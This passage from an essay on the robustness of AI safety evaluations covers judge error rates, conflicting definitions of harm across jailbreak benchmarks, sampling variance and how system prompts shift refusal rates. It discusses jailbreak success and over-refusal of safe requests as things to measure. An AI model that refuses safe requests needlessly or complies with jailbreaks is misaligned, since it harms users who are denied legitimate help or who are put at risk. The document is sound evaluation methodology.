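Making more than about 1,000 calls to the judges helped little. Messing recommends starting with a small pilot that crosses the choices likely to vary in use, because one or two of them usually account for most of the variance, and which ones depends on the application.

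These figures describe the precision of an average. Adding a judge makes an average more precise but never narrows the bounds, so the 49 percent doesn't apply to an extreme bounds test. The advice about repetition probably still applies, because asking the same judge about the same response eight times is a poor use of money if a different judge would disagree with all eight answers.

Repetition is more useful when the model under test writes a new response each time. Wang found that variation between a model's answers to the same question typically adds more error to a paired comparison than the choice of questions does, though the tests were mostly of coding and mathematics. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, a paired comparison can reliably detect a difference between two models of about 8 points or more. Averaging over many answers to each problem lowers that threshold to between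 2 and 4 points.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how much responses vary within one configuration. Four small open models answered each of 876 harmful requests five times at each of four temperatures, with a different random seed every time. A judge labeled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of requests received more than one label across the 20 responses.

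For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen calculated how often one response, or the majority of three, matched the majority label of all five at the same temperature:

| Temperature | One response | Three responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 95.1% | 97.4% |
| 0.7 | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| 1.0 | 90.3% | 94.8% |

One response per request is therefore nearly enough at temperature 0, but higher temperatures need more. The percentages make smaller samples look somewhat more reliable than they are, because the responses being checked are among the five they are checked against. The study also can't show whether five responses are enough, because it uses those five as the standard.

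The overall rate varies less than individual labels do because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose a model is equally likely to give a harmful or non-harmful response to 10 percent of 400 requests, and its label never changes on the rest. A new set of responses would typically move the harmful-response rate by about 0.8 points, or by 0.35 if the evaluator averages five responses per request. The 0.8-point change is much smaller than a 24-point swing, but larger than the 0.6-point reversal between Kimi K2.5 and Sonnet 4.6.

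Temperature 0 doesn't remove the variation completely. Llama 3.1 8B wrote exactly the same text all five times for 73 percent of the requests, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 18 percent, probably because of tiny rounding differences in the hardware. The judge was also inconsistent, giving mixed labels on nine of the 154 requests to which Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical responses. An evaluator can easily check for this by sending the judge the same sample of responses twice.

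When there are too many configurations to test in full, the evaluator can search for the extremes. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023) does this for prompt formats. Its "performance interval," the lowest to the highest score over a set of plausible formats, is the same as extreme bounds. The method uses half of a fixed evaluation budget to look for the highest score and half to look for the lowest. In each round it tests a format on a few more items, favoring the formats most likely to be the extreme one given the results so far.

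A claim in one direction needs only half of this search. In the example with 96 configurations, the claim is that model A's rate is at least 5 points lower than model B's, so only the smallest lead matters. The evaluator could run a pilot of all 96 configurations on 50 of the 400 requests, which takes an eighth of the responses and judge calls, and keep the handful with the smallest leads. Keeping only one would be risky because results from 50 requests are noisy. The evaluator would then run that handful on the other 350 requests and use only those results for the bound. Luck in the pilot can't distort those measurements, although the pilot may have eliminated the configuration with the true minimum. If the lead in any admissible configuration is clearly below 5 points, the claim has failed under the extreme bounds rule, and the evaluator can stop and save the rest of the budget.

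## Tracing why configurations disagree

Suppose an evaluator runs the 96 configurations chosen earlier to test whether model A's harmful-response rate is at least 5 points lower than model B's, and the smallest lead is 1 point. The finding is fragile under Leamer's rule, but the bounds alone can't show whether model A really behaves worse in some settings, one judge labels responses badly, or the configurations count different things as harmful. The evaluator should find out before anyone acts on the verdict, because each explanation affects the claim differently.

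| Cause of the disagreement | Check | What happens to the claim |
|---|---|---|
| A judge makes too many errors | Compare its labels with human labels | Drop the configurations that use that judge |
| Configurations measure different things | Compare their definitions of harm | Split it into one claim per definition |
| The model behaves differently in different settings | Hold the scoring fixed and vary the setting | Narrow it to the settings where it holds |

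A developer has an incentive to look for faults only in the configurations that weaken its claim, so the checks must also cover those that support it. If no check explains why the results differ, the finding remains fragile.

### Finding the choice responsible

Because the evaluator tested every combination of options, finding the source of the disagreement is mostly arithmetic. For each option, the evaluator averages model A's lead over all the configurations that include it. In invented numbers, the result might look like this:

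| Choice | Average lead under each option, in points |
|---|---|
| System prompt | Standard 9.0, none 3.0 |
| Sampling | Most likely text 6.2, service setting 5.8 |
| Judge model | P 6.4, Q 6.1, R 5.5 |
| Judge prompt | 5.7 to 6.3 across the four wordings |
| Scoring threshold | 3 out of 5: 6.3, 4 out of 5: 5.7 |

The system prompt has by far the largest effect. Averages can hide a problem that occurs in only one combination of settings, so the evaluator should also list the configurations where the lead is below 5 points and see what they share. If all of them lack a system prompt, the judges are probably not the cause. If all of them use judge R, people should label some of the responses that R scored differently from P and Q. They should also label a random sample, because judges can agree and still be wrong.

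### Testing a judge against human labels

Just reading some responses next to their scores can reveal a fault. Gringras found a bug this way in the answer-extraction code, which had created a false 48-point gap in factual-recall scores.

Most judge errors are less obvious, and they are often mainly in one direction. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared four judges with human labels on 200 responses. The best judge, GPT-4o-mini, matched the human labels on 93 percent of them, but 13 of its 14 errors labeled a harmful response safe, so it understated the sample's harmful-response rate by 6 points. The three-evaluator setup in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) had a similar bias. It matched human labels on 89 percent of 600 responses and flagged only 2.3 percent of those that were not jailbroken, but it missed 23.6 percent of the successful jailbreaks.

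*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports errors mostly in the other direction. On a set of 859 human-labeled responses, its ensemble of judges missed 16.4 percent of the hazardous responses and flagged 37.9 percent of the safe ones. If 60 of 400 responses are truly harmful (15 percent), a judge with the first set of error rates would report about 13 percent and a judge with the second about 45 percent. Neither would have met the standard for judges in the completed set above.

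Newer judges still make errors. In *DailySafe* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 matched manually checked safety labels on 269 of 300 conversations, or 89.7 percent.

An error rate measured on one set of responses may not apply to another. The ensemble used by Maple and colleagues flagged 37.9 percent of the safe responses in the labeled set, but they report an unsafe-response rate of 18.65 percent under attack. The ensemble must therefore have wrongly flagged a far smaller share of safe responses in the benchmark as a whole. In the *AI Security Leaderboard* data, the evaluators missed 33 percent of the jailbreaks in biology and 11.4 percent in cybersecurity, so a model that was equally unsafe in both fields would look safer in biology.

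Attacks on the model can also make its responses harder to judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 human labels on responses to HarmBench requests, many of them produced by automated attacks, and found that four specialized safety judges did little better than chance. The judges would probably do better in an ordinary run, because people labeled only responses that another automated judge had flagged as harmful, which left out most plain refusals. Still, evaluators who want to use a judge on jailbroken responses should test it on that kind of response first.

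The human labels need checking too. Nine reviewers independently labeled 40 of the responses in the MLCommons set. Their reliability was 0.88 for the final verdict, but only 0.54 for whether a response treated the harmful behavior as acceptable and 0.63 for whether it helped someone carry it out. A single reviewer labeled the rest. When a judge disagrees with one person on a borderline response, a second person should look at it before the evaluator counts an error.

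### Five prompt sets crossed with five scorers

A judge can be accurate by its own definition of harm and still disagree with another judge. Maple and colleagues note that some jailbreak studies count any response that isn't an explicit refusal as a success, others require a substantive attempt to answer, and still others require a response that achieves the harmful goal.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell measured how much such differences matter by crossing the prompts and scorers of five benchmarks. A scorer here means the judge model, its instructions and the threshold for calling a response unsafe. The benchmarks might seem interchangeable because they all take their categories of harm from AI companies' usage policies.

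The unsafe rate had a median standard deviation of 0.155 (15.5 percentage points) when Khan and Hadfield-Menell changed the scorer and kept the prompts, and 0.099 when they changed the prompts and kept the scorer. The choice of scorer therefore seems to matter more than the choice of prompts, though this was true of only 8 of the 13 models and they call the comparison suggestive.

The scorers' definitions explain much of the disagreement. The last column of this table gives each scorer's unsafe rate for the same responses to the ForbiddenQuestions prompts:

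| Scorer | What counts as unsafe | Judge model | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Gives some level of answer | ChatGLM2-6B | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | Doesn't refuse, and is specific and convincing | GPT-4o-mini | 45% |
| HarmEval | Raises an ethical concern | GPT-4o-mini | 35% |
| HEx-PHI | Complies with a request that violates policy (4 or 5 on a 5-point scale) | GPT-4o-mini | 29% |
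| JailbreakBench | Contains specific harmful details | Llama-3-70B | 12% |

Three of the scorers use the same judge model but differ by 16 points, so that part of the spread must come from their instructions and thresholds. For the other two, the study can't separate the judge model's effect from that of the rest of the scorer.

The prompts also affect how much scorers disagree. HarmEval's prompts, which an automated filter selected for toxic wording, had the largest standard deviation across scorers, 0.197. StrongREJECT's had the smallest, 0.107. StrongREJECT uses requests chosen for their specific, checkable answers, which probably leave fewer borderline responses.

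Khan and Hadfield-Menell also compared the models' ranks, which removes differences that arise only because one scorer flags more responses than another. They left out the ForbiddenQuestions scorer for this step. The six most stable models, including the safest and two of the least safe, had rank standard deviations of at most 0.78. Seven models in the middle and upper part of the ranking, including the finance model that moved across nine places, had standard deviations of 1.3 to 2.6.

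Agreement also depended on the type of harm. For each category of harm, Khan and Hadfield-Menell measured how strongly model rankings correlated across benchmarks. They compared this with how strongly the rankings for different categories correlated within a single benchmark. If a category means the same thing in every benchmark, the first correlation should be higher.

| Category | Same category, different benchmarks | Different categories, same benchmark |
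|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Physical harm | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Political campaigning | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Privacy | 0.29 | 0.69 |

Only four of the ten categories passed, all by small margins. For privacy, a model's rank depends more on the benchmark than on the category. Many of the most disputed responses explained how something harmful works, such as how surveillance cameras can reveal private information. Some scorers penalized any substantive explanation, while others penalized only step-by-step detail. The analysis is exploratory because it matched categories by label, and prompts under the same label can differ. But it suggests that findings about fraud may well carry over to another benchmark, and that researchers who report findings about privacy should state which definition of privacy they used.

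### Was it fair to exclude the ForbiddenQuestions scorer?

Khan and Hadfield-Menell excluded this scorer from comparisons between models because it labeled nearly everything unsafe, both on its own prompt set and on the others. Excluding it cuts the swing on the ForbiddenQuestions prompts from 85 points to 33. When a scorer is near its ceiling, a claim about the size of a difference can also fail regardless of how the models behave. For example, if two models both score about 97 percent, neither can lead the other by 10 points.

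Excluding the ForbiddenQuestions scorer is reasonable, but the reason they gave depends on the results. An evaluator could have found a better reason in the scorers' instructions before running any prompts. This scorer counts any answer as unsafe, so it doesn't measure harm under a definition that requires harmful content. By the same argument, StrongREJECT and HarmEval don't belong in one set, since a response can raise an ethical concern without being specific. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer could still support a separate claim about how often models answer questions on forbidden topics, if it measures that accurately.

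The evaluator could test whether the scorer mistakes refusals for answers by giving it 50 plain refusals before the main run. If it labeled most of them as answers, it would be faulty even by its own definition. The 97 percent rate alone can't settle this, because some of the 13 models had been altered to remove their refusals and may really have answered almost everything.

The evaluator could also exclude a scorer for hitting the ceiling, if they wrote the rule down first and applied it to scorers at the floor too. For example, the plan might exclude any scorer that labels more than 95 percent or fewer than 2 percent of a varied set of test responses unsafe. The set has to include responses that people consider harmful, or the rule would remove accurate scorers whenever all the models were safe.

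### Judges that keep to their own definition

Comparing written definitions works only if judges follow them. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* with 13 judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When they removed the definition of safety from the judges' instructions, accuracy hardly changed, so the judges were evidently already applying a similar definition.

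Alloula and colleagues then changed the definition of "unsafe" that they gave the judges. Under one version, any mention of self-harm was safe and any mention of sexual content was unsafe. Under another, every mention of a sensitive topic was unsafe, even a neutral request for information. On a set of 779 items in four languages, more than 15 percent of the labels should have changed, but the judges changed only about 5 percent. At least a tenth of their labels were therefore wrong under the new definition.

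The judges seem to have understood the new rules, because they changed more than twice as many labels when Alloula and colleagues asked for "class 1" or "class 2" under the same rules, without mentioning safety. Most of these tests used requests rather than models' responses, but the results for responses were similar.

A judge may have the agreed definition in its prompt and still apply another, especially if the definition is vague. This makes it harder to tell a faulty judge from one that measures something else. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala et al., 2026) asked six judges whether responses were safe. The judges were fairly close on violence, but they differed on advice in regulated fields such as finance. Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled most of these responses unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give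 such advice, while the other judges labeled most of them safe.

An evaluator can check for this before the main run by changing the definition in a way that should reverse the labels of a few dozen known responses. If the labels stay the same, the judge is probably using its own definition. Agreement between paraphrases of the prompt can't rule this out, because the judge may ignore the definition in all of them. A difference between paraphrases doesn't show that the judge follows the definition either, because judges can apparently react to wording even when they don't respond to a change in meaning. Zhang's judge prompts all defined harm the same way and still produced a 24-point swing.

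### Predicting what another configuration will report

Ericsson's idea of encompassing is that a good model should explain the results of rival models. An evaluator can use it to test an explanation for why configurations disagree. Someone who thinks one configuration is right should be able to predict the results from the others.

Suppose that two scorers differ only in how bad a response has to be before it counts as harmful. In this invented example, people have graded every response from three models by how much help it gives:

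| Model | At least some useful information | At least partial instructions | Complete instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 12% | 5% |
| B | 30% | 18% | 8% |
| C | 45% | 28% | 12% |

Stricter definitions of harm lower every model's rate but don't change the models' order, so the claim that model A is safer than model B is robust. The claim that A's rate is below 15 percent is fragile because it fails under the loosest definition. The claim that A leads B by at least 5 points is also fragile, because the lead is only 3 points under the strictest definition.

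The grades fully explain the disagreement, because an evaluator who has them can predict all nine rates exactly. The yes-or-no labels from the first column aren't enough to predict the other two columns, so it makes sense to have judges record a grade and to apply the threshold afterward.

A stricter threshold can never raise a model's rate, but it can change how the models rank. Suppose model D gives some useful information in 50 percent of its responses, partial instructions in 10 percent and complete instructions in 2 percent. It is the least safe of the four models by the first definition and the safest by the other two. The evaluator should then make two separate claims, that D is worse than the other models at withholding information and that it is better at withholding instructions.

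When the judges share a definition but make different errors, the prediction uses their error rates. If a judge catches a share *h* of harmful responses and flags a share *f* of safe ones, then

true rate = (reported rate − *f*) / (*h* − *f*)

Suppose judge P catches 95 percent of harmful responses, flags 10 percent of safe ones and reports that 23.6 percent of responses are harmful. The true rate should be 16 percent. Judge Q catches 90 percent of harmful responses and flags 2 percent of safe ones, so it should report about 16.1 percent. If it does, the judges' known errors explain the gap. If Q reports 25 percent, either the error rates don't apply to these responses or the two judges are measuring different things.

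Real judges often differ in their thresholds. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that on essays scored from 0 to 1,000, judges' average marks ranged from 30 points above the human standard to 189 below it. Correlations and rankings don't reveal such a shift, because subtracting 100 points from every essay's score changes neither.

A single threshold per judge doesn't explain everything, however. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine language models rate social media comments on ten questions about hate speech. They described the log-odds of choosing one rating over the next lower one as

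hatefulness of the comment − difficulty of the question − threshold of the rater − threshold of the rating

The models' ratings put the comments in much the same order as the human ratings did (rank correlation 0.916). All nine models had a lower threshold for rating comments as hateful than the median human. But when Sachdeva and Boudol allowed each model's threshold to vary by question, 30 of the 90 adjustments were statistically significant. The models applied the general label "hate speech" more readily than their overall thresholds predicted, and generally applied the labels for dehumanization and calls for violence or genocide less readily. Changing the question could therefore change how much models and humans disagreed, even with the same raters and comments.

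A successful prediction doesn't show that either configuration is right, because one judge's verdicts can perfectly predict another's when both make the same errors. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges were nearly unanimous on some HarmBench behaviors but consistently disagreed with the human labels, so the evaluator needs human labels even when the judges agree.

### Holding the scoring fixed

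If the judges are accurate and use the same definition, the remaining disagreement may come from how the model behaves. To check, the evaluator keeps the requests, judge, judge prompt and threshold the same and changes only the setting being tested.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, did this for system prompts. They gave 13 models the same requests under eight kinds of system prompt, including one that told the model to refuse harmful requests and one that told it to answer directly when safe. To describe the effect, they used two measures:

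*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [ *z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*) ]

*H* is the share of unsafe requests the model refuses, *F* is the share of safe requests it refuses, and *z* converts a share to the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. A higher *d′* means the model separates unsafe requests from safe ones better. A lower *c* means it refuses more requests of both kinds.

The system prompt mainly affected *c*, which averaged 0.30 with the refusal prompts and 0.55 with the answering prompts, and was lower with the refusal prompts for all 13 models. Differences in *d′* were smaller and less consistent. For a model with a *d′* of 2.4, these averages mean refusing about 82 percent of unsafe requests and 7 percent of safe ones with the refusal prompts, against 74 and 4 percent with the answering prompts. A benchmark made up only of unsafe requests would count the 8-point rise in refusals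 as an improvement in safety, but would not measure the 3-point rise in refusals of safe requests.

A judge's errors can change between configurations even when the judge stays the same, because a new system prompt can also change the style of the responses. Gupta and Tanwisuth found that their judge agreed with one person's labels on 68.6 percent of 105 responses. That is a lot of disagreement, even though choosing among six types of response, as the judge had to, is harder than deciding between harmful and safe. The evaluator should have people label some responses from each setting.

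A setting can also change the question without anyone noticing. In the study by Gringras, the scaffold that splits a task among several copies of the model lowered measured safety by 7.3 points on average. Most of the benchmarks used multiple-choice questions, and the scaffold usually failed to pass on the answer options, which may explain the drop. In a sample of 150 tasks, the options appeared in 75 of the inputs to the step that divides up the work and in at most five of the inputs at any worker position. The largest drops were on two multiple-choice benchmarks, which supports this explanation, although two other sets of multiple-choice questions showed no significant drop. An evaluator should therefore read what the model received in each setting before concluding that it became less safe.

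In the example of models A and B, suppose the requests reached both models intact and people confirmed the labels with and without a system prompt. Then the drop in model A's average lead from 9 points to 3 without the system prompt is real, and it would be wrong to exclude those configurations as faulty. If every configuration with a system prompt shows a lead of at least 5 points, the developer can keep the claim by adding "with each model's standard system prompt." The narrower claim is useful to people who use the chat services, but a business that runs model A without that prompt can't rely on it.
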